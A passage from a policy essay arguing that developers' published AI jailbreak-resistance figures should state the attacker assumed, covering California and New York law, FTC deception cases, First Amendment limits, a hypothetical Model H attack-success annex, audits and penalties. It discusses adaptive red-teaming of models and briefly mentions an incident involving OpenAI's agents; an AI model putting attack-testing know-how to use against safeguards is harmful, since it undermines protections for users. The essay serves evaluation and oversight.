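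A large developer could bind itself to the disclosure under SB 53, which requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with that framework. If Anthropic promised in its framework to state the attacker it assumed with every figure about those risks, California could enforce the promise. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to national and international standards, so a standard on attacker models would have some influence even before any law required its use.

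California would have to change its statute to compel disclosure because, as DWT notes, the agency in charge has no broad power to make rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is otherwise similar but lets the state's Department of Financial Services adopt regulations "as needed". The department could require summaries of test results to include the attacker model. It would have a weaker case for requiring this for figures unrelated to catastrophic risk. Fines start at $1 million for a first violation and can reach $3 million for later ones.

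Both laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The developer must explain the redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years. The same arrangement would suit any sensitive details in an attacker model.

Both laws may also face a federal challenge. A presidential order directs US agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks these two could be prime targets. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then verify. Verification will be difficult if the evidence doesn't include who attacked the model.

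### Deceptive claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and it applies to AI without mentioning it. Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a statement or omission is deceptive if it matters to consumers and is likely to mislead those who act reasonably. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of evidence, such as a laboratory test, the company must have at least that level of evidence.

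The FTC's case against Workado shows how the agency applies these rules to performance figures. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that the company had built the tool for academic writing, and that independent tests on general text found it only 53% accurate. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A safety figure from a static test can mislead readers in the same way if they assume it also applies to attackers who adapt.

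IntelliVision's case is closer still because it involved a claim about resisting an attacker. The company had claimed that photographs and videos couldn't fool its face recognition software, and in December 2024 the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence. The settlement requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about how well the software works.

Both cases ended in settlements, which don't bind other companies, and neither established that leaving out the attacker is always deceptive. OpenAI could also argue that its 91.5% is literally true of the tests it ran. The FTC would have to show that customers took the figure to mean something more, such as resistance to attackers who keep trying.

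Section 5 can reach some claims that a rule about numbers would miss. Brinsa points out that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" may be harmless in one context and a testable product claim in another. "Strong" is probably too vague to test. But OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" compares two named models on something OpenAI measured, so the FTC could ask for the measurements.

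On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed those two companies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly ask for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to request information from METR, a non-profit that tests models, and may therefore learn who the attackers were in tests whose public results don't describe them. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and by early October the FTC hadn't said whether it was considering a case about deception, unfairness or both.

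The FTC could model a general requirement on its rule for home audio amplifiers. Sellers used to advertise high wattages measured under favourable conditions. In 1974 the FTC adopted a rule requiring anyone who advertised an amplifier's power to state the electrical load, frequency range and distortion at which it produced that power. In 2024 the agency also set the test conditions. An AI rule could likewise start by requiring safety claims to state the attacker they assume, then set a minimum attacker once testers agree on one.

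Making a rule would take longer today because Congress has since added steps to the procedure. The FTC must also have reason to believe that the deceptive practice is prevalent. But a company that broke the rule could be fined for a first offence, which is generally not possible under Section 5 alone. Guidance would be faster, though it wouldn't bind companies. The FTC could publish examples of safety claims that need a qualification, as it has done for environmental claims such as "recyclable".

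### The White House framework and the standards bodies

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. While the framework is unpublished, a company could follow it and readers of the company's safety figures would still not know which attacker the tests assumed. If the framework asks for an attacker model, publishing the framework would be an easy improvement. A company that publicly promised to follow the framework and then didn't could also face a deception case under Section 5.

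NIST is well placed to write a reporting format because it already has a taxonomy of attackers' knowledge and capabilities. In early 2026 it released a draft for comment, AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks for language models and reporting the results. A standard of this kind suits tests with fixed prompts, but it is less suited to a month of work by skilled people whose methods change as they learn. A full attacker model would therefore need more than a benchmark standard.

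ISO and IEC's 42119 series on testing AI includes a project on red teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The project was still in development in 2025. An international standard would have the widest reach, because European standards bodies could adopt it, California and New York developers would have to address it in their frameworks, and the FTC could treat it as evidence of what competent testers do. None of these effects is automatic. If the standard only requires testers to "document the threat model" internally, readers will still see a percentage without being told what attacker it assumes.

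### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, a law that makes companies say something can violate their freedom of speech, but courts are more lenient when the law makes a seller add facts to an advertisement. In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. The government may impose such a requirement if the information is factual, uncontroversial and about the seller's own services, and if the requirement is justified, reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

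A statement of the assumed attacker fits this description fairly well. "One attempt per request, with prompts written for older models" is a fact about the developer's own test, and the percentage can mislead without it. Requiring a grade such as "weakly tested" is riskier. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a rule requiring companies to report that products were not "found to be DRC conflict free", partly because the phrase implied a moral judgment. A developer might make the same objection to printing a grade beside its figure, but would find it harder to object to stating that it tested one attempt per request.

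The length of a required disclosure can also affect whether it survives in court. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required unlicensed pregnancy centres to include a 29-word notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. The Court observed that the notice could drown out a two-word message, and that California had not shown the harm it wanted to prevent was more than hypothetical. A rule for AI should therefore require only one short sentence beside the percentage, with a link to the rest. Its drafters should also put on record cases in which the attacker changed the result, such as Nasr and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 Mini.

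Requiring developers to publish safety figures at all would be harder to defend. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two state laws. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court treated both as forcing companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A count of successful attacks is more factual than a definition of hate speech, but a developer could still argue that deciding which outputs are dangerous is a matter of opinion. A developer that chooses to publish a percentage has already made that decision, so requiring it to state its criterion would compel less additional speech.

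Setting a minimum attacker raises a different problem, because it would stop a company from publishing a true figure from a weaker test. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the appeals court in Washington told the FDA that it couldn't ban health claims about food supplements for lacking strong scientific support without first considering whether a disclaimer would prevent deception. By that reasoning, a court might ask why "tested only against old prompts" wouldn't be enough. But in *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), which involved a company that had misleadingly advertised pomegranate juice as a treatment for disease, the same court let the FTC require one randomised trial, though not two, before the company made such claims again. A minimum attacker would therefore be more likely to survive in court as a remedy for a developer that had misled people than as a condition for every developer.

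These more lenient rules apply mainly to commercial speech. Academic researchers who publish attack results aren't selling the models they attack, so their papers would normally receive full constitutional protection. A law covering every published safety figure would apply to Nasr and colleagues as well as OpenAI, which could help someone challenge it in court. Lawmakers would do better to limit the duty to developers' claims about their own products. Journals and conferences can ask everyone else for the same information, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

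## How the requirement could be written and checked

Anyone drafting this requirement has to decide which claims trigger it, what developers must state, in what terms, and where the statement must appear. Each choice affects how easily a developer could comply and still mislead people.

### Which claims trigger the duty

The simplest rule would apply whenever a developer publishes a safety figure about its own product. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests a narrower rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It would cover papers that use their results to argue that a model is fit for release, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards, but would exempt a bare benchmark score. This works for papers because they state their conclusions. A launch post can print "refuses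 91.5%" and leave readers to conclude that the model is safe, so a rule for developers should cover the figure itself.

The rule should also cover comparisons based on a test, such as "more robust to jailbreaks than our last model", but not vague words like "strong".

Some test results need no attacker statement. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers often attack a model to find examples of failure, not to measure anything. A developer needs the statement if it reports that its testers found no jailbreaks, since that is a claim about how rare jailbreaks are, but not if it only describes a jailbreak they found and fixed.

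### What the statement contains

A safety claim would have to state how far the attacker adapted, how many turns and attempts they had, what access they had, and what counted as success. Readers also need the test date and the exact system tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to state which version of the model they evaluated, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which filters and other components were running, and what remains uncertain.

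Developers would describe adaptation with the grades from 0 to 4, count attempts and turns separately, and list each kind of access. The vocabulary should also specify whether a higher or lower figure means a safer result. In an invented example, Vishwarupe and colleagues write that training "reduces" a refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. If every developer reported attack success rates, a lower number would always mean a safer result.

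A short line stating the assumed attacker would appear beside the figure wherever the developer publishes it, including in advertisements, with a link to a technical annex. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a similar reporting tool that presents the same record in a detailed view for researchers and a plain one for policymakers. When settings are missing, researchers see them listed, while policymakers see a statement that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

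The following example is hypothetical, and both Model H and its results are invented. The developer's announcement reads:

> In our tests, attackers got working attack code from Model H for 44% of requests.
>
> *Attackers with ordinary API accounts saw the replies and had up to 100 tries of ten messages each, but did not know how the filters work.*

The annex reads:

| Item | Entry for Model H (hypothetical) |
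|---|---|
| System and date | Production version of 12 October 2026 with all filters on, tested from 14 to 20 October |
| Adaptation | Grade 2. The attacker saw replies and revised, without knowing the defence, which did not change during the test |
| Turns and attempts | Up to ten turns per attempt, and all 100 attempts completed on each of 200 goals |
| Goals reached | 12 (6%) within one attempt, 42 (21%) within ten, 88 (44%) within 100 |
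| Successful attempts | 1,640 of 20,000 (8.2%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the 44%: 37% to 51%. A second full run reached 85 goals |
| Variants | Three settings of the attack program reached 61, 74 and 88 goals. The announcement uses the highest |
| Preparation | 30 hours of practice on an earlier model |
| Access | The attacker wrote the system prompt but could not start the model's reply. Approved customers can also fine-tune the model |
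| Success criterion | Code that works against a test server |
| Judge | A language model that played no part in guiding the attack. Two specialists confirmed the first success on each goal |
| Judge's errors | On 300 replies labelled by specialists, it recognised 45 of 50 successes and wrongly flagged 1 of 250 failures |
| Wrong refusals | 18 of 300 legitimate security requests (6%) |
| Expiry | 20 April 2027, or when the model, filters or default instructions change |

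The row on variants follows *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), which argues that a single success rate is incomplete without the spread across the tested versions of an attack. The rows on the judge and the second run draw on Nguyen and colleagues, who want testers to repeat complete runs and, where possible, to keep the final judge separate from the one that guides the attack.

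The specialists' check matters more as the number of attempts grows. Model H's judge wrongly flags only 0.4% of failures. But if its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm within 100 attempts on about a third of the goals that the attacker never reached:

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

A rule that requires results at 100 attempts therefore also has to require someone to confirm the successes.

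### Three strengths of rule

Suppose the developer of Model H would rather not publish the 44% figure, and has also replayed old jailbreak prompts against the model. The table shows what the developer could publish under three rules.

| Rule | Weakest test allowed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Old prompts, tried once | 2% | Not required | Not required |
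| Disclosure at fixed attempt counts | Old prompts, repeated | 2% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Disclosure with a minimum attacker | An attacker who sees replies and revises | 6% | 21% | 44% |

If the rule required only disclosure, the developer could truthfully announce that attacks on Model H succeed only 2% of the time, and that it tried one old jailbreak prompt per request without revising it. A specialist would recognise that the test was weak, but couldn't tell that the developer had also run a stronger one in which 44% of attacks succeeded. A competitor that published 21% from an adaptive test would look about ten times worse.

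Reporting results at fixed attempt counts would stop the developer from hiding an attack that works on the tenth try. But it does little when the attacker keeps replaying failed prompts, because more attempts then add almost nothing. The nearly flat results might even reassure readers, who could take them as evidence that persistence doesn't help attackers.

Requiring developers to test against a minimum attacker would close this gap. The standard could define that attacker as someone who has a customer's access, sees the replies and can make 100 attempts, revising between them, and leave the choice of method to the tester. The developer could still report the 2%, as long as the 44% appeared beside it. But an attacker who knew how Model H's filters worked might reach 60% of the goals, and the rule wouldn't require the developer to test for that. Developers could also choose a weak attack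 program that still meets the description.

Any of the three could also require a developer that publishes a safety figure to report the highest success rate it obtained against the same safeguards and type of misuse in the previous six months. This would reveal the 44% without requiring any new test. On its own, this addition would reward developers who avoid strong tests, so it works best together with a minimum attacker.

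### Logs and repeat tests

Somebody has to check what developers disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude in their Carnegie report that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

Published results are a poor starting point. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting an outsider would need to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of a reply. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

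These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, and a missing setting doesn't make a result wrong. But a regulator with only the public record could not faithfully repeat most of the tests in it.

The rule should therefore require developers to keep every prompt, reply and judgment, along with the versions of the model, filters and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse. If each exchange in Model H's main test ran to 1,000 words, the full record would take up about a gigabyte, which is cheap to store.

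Developers should also register each test before running it, so that an auditor can see which results they left out. Medicine offers some evidence that this matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the trials published before 2000, when researchers rarely registered their main outcome in advance, 57% reported a benefit, compared with 8% of later trials. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

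An independent laboratory could then repeat the test on fresh requests. If the developer's 2% figure were right, 50 requests should produce about one success, and five or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 audits. However, if the original test was weak, repeating it exactly would only confirm the figure it produced. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* compares a compliance-only audit to a detective who checks only whether an alibi is consistent. It recommends that auditors also replicate developers' evaluations and run their own attacks on the safeguards.

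Developers promise little third-party replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on this measure because OpenAI committed to work with outside evaluators only when it thought deeper testing was warranted and feasible.

Auditors also need independence. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the non-profit METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Its findings may still be right, but an auditor that depends on free credits from a developer has a reason to avoid displeasing that developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and observe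 a waiting period before moving to or from the industry. It also recommends that a separate body audit the auditors.

### Spot audits, expiry and penalties

A regulator could pick a few published figures at random each quarter, ask the developer to supply the logs within days, and have a laboratory repeat some of the tests. Most audits would only have to check that the attacker stated beside the figure matched the log and that the developer had not omitted a stronger registered test.

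Figures also need an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For Model H, the 44% figure would lapse when the developer added a new filter, even if the filter made the model safer. The developer could keep the figure online with the words "tested on earlier safeguards" until it reran the test. The fixed end date covers cases where the safeguards stay the same but attackers improve.

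Penalties should depend on the fault. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a scale for conference papers that starts with a request for revision and ends with rejection for authors who claim confidentiality in bad faith. A regulator could likewise begin by ordering a correction everywhere the figure appeared, and reserve fines for developers who ignore the order, destroy logs or knowingly misdescribe the attacker.

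Fines alone may not deter large companies. If a developer faced a 1 in 20 chance of an audit and a $1 million fine, the expected cost of a false statement would be $50,000, a trivial sum for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. Having to publish a correction as prominently as the original claim might deter it more.

### How disclosure rules have worked elsewhere

Companies often ignore disclosure duties that nobody enforces. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The FDA had not yet fined any sponsor for missing the deadline.

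It is also hard to prove that disclosure improves safety. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall in illness largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier numbers. The grades may have changed how restaurants behaved on inspection day without making diners healthier.

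Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites tobacco companies as a precedent for firms distorting public understanding despite the available evidence. The advocacy group argues that without compulsory outside checks, California could enforce SB 53 only against fairly egregious violations. A requirement to state the assumed attacker would have the same limit if nobody could inspect the logs.

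### Objections and replies

Developers might respond to the rule by publishing fewer figures. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a similar objection, that stricter standards would push companies away from peer-reviewed conferences. They reply that if a company can't support a claim even in confidence, readers have learned something about the claim. The reply is weaker for launch posts, because a company that drops a percentage can still advertise "our safest model yet", and readers may not notice what is missing. It would help to apply the rule to comparative claims like that one, and large customers could refuse to buy without a figure. Developers would probably still withhold some figures, which would do little harm in a case like Model H's 2% but would deprive readers of useful information if the figure were an honestly reported 44%.

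Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the strongest form of the objection that details help attackers, which is that some tests of biological or cyber misuse are too dangerous to publish. They propose three levels of disclosure. Authors publish everything needed to repeat the test if that is safe, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel. If they can't do either, they may mention the result but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. An attacker statement, like the sentence suggested for the infusion pump's manual, gives criminals little help. The developer should still confine the successful prompts, and perhaps the name of the best attack, to the regulator's file.

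OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* warns against creating unnecessary barriers for startups. Stating the attacker takes little work for a company that has already run the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that authors would need several hours to complete their much longer inventory of claims. Reuel and colleagues note, however, that developers have rarely adopted documentation forms that evaluators have to fill in by hand, and their own tool extracts the details from existing records instead.

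The stronger rules cost more. At an assumed 20 cents per attempt, trying each of Model H's 200 goals once would cost $40, and trying each 100 times would cost $4,000. Independent audits could cost far more than either. Small developers could therefore have to state the attacker they assume but be exempt from the minimum-attacker rule and from paying for audits, unless they claim to prevent catastrophic misuse.

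The categories may also go out of date. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised a related concern about SB 813, a California bill on AI auditors, arguing that official schemes could favour particular methods before the field has matured. This is a good reason not to write the name of an attack program, or the number 100, into a statute. The four items should last longer, since cryptographers have for decades described attackers by knowledge, access and effort.

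Regular revision can keep the minimum attacker that developers must assume up to date. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates to the law every year in light of new technology and international standards, according to the Governor of California (2025). CNAS proposes monthly meetings between US agencies and developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead, which could also show when the minimum attacker has become too weak.

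Readers may mistake a precise statement for a guarantee. The Business Software Alliance similarly warns that a state designation can itself lend auditors credibility. In an experiment on conflicts of interest, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more when the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose the incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

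An attacker statement could have the same effect if developers treated it as permission to make bolder claims. The statement should therefore name an important limit of the test, as Model H's does, and carry no seal or official logo. A regulator should try the wording on ordinary readers first, because nobody has yet shown how they would interpret it.

### A standards body, a regulator or neither

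A standards body is better placed than a regulator to define the terms, because its members can debate what counts as one attempt and revise the definition without waiting for a legislature. A regulator, unlike a standards body, can decide who must comply, demand logs and impose penalties.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's federal blueprint for listing requirements, such as comparable transparency reports and outside audits, without stating the earlier steps they depend on. One such step for an attacker statement is agreeing on a shared vocabulary. If two developers count attempts differently, a law that makes both publish the number will produce figures that seem comparable but measure different things.

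Regulators could start before an international standard is finished by requiring the four items in plain language. That alone would show that the 2% came from old prompts. They could add the grades and fixed attempt counts when the standard is ready, and a minimum attacker after laboratories have shown that they get similar results from the same test.

Working groups required by a new California law, SB 813, could adopt a vocabulary for describing attackers. The bill became law in September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028 a state agency must take steps to select and regulate independent organisations that assess AI risks, and it must convene the working groups to help identify standards. The scheme is voluntary, so no developer has to hire one of these organisations (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety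 Risks*). A newer proposal, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

The main argument for keeping the attacker statement voluntary is that it is too early to require one. The Business Software Alliance argues that AI auditing methods are still developing, and that governments should support bodies such as ISO instead of creating their own schemes. It also fears that courts could come to expect voluntary audits. A specialist quoted by CIO Dive expects California's framework to lead to more "required or expected audits". Voluntary reporting lets testers try different formats, and MLCommons has described the attacker it assumes in detail without a law requiring it.

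These arguments are stronger against compulsory audits and a minimum attacker than against disclosure alone. A developer can state that it tried each prompt once without a mature auditing industry. Voluntary disclosure also fails where readers need it most, because developers with the weakest tests have the most reason to leave out the description. Conferences, large customers and insurers could reduce that problem before any law takes effect by refusing to rely on figures without an attacker statement, but they couldn't stop a developer from publishing such figures to everyone else in a launch post.
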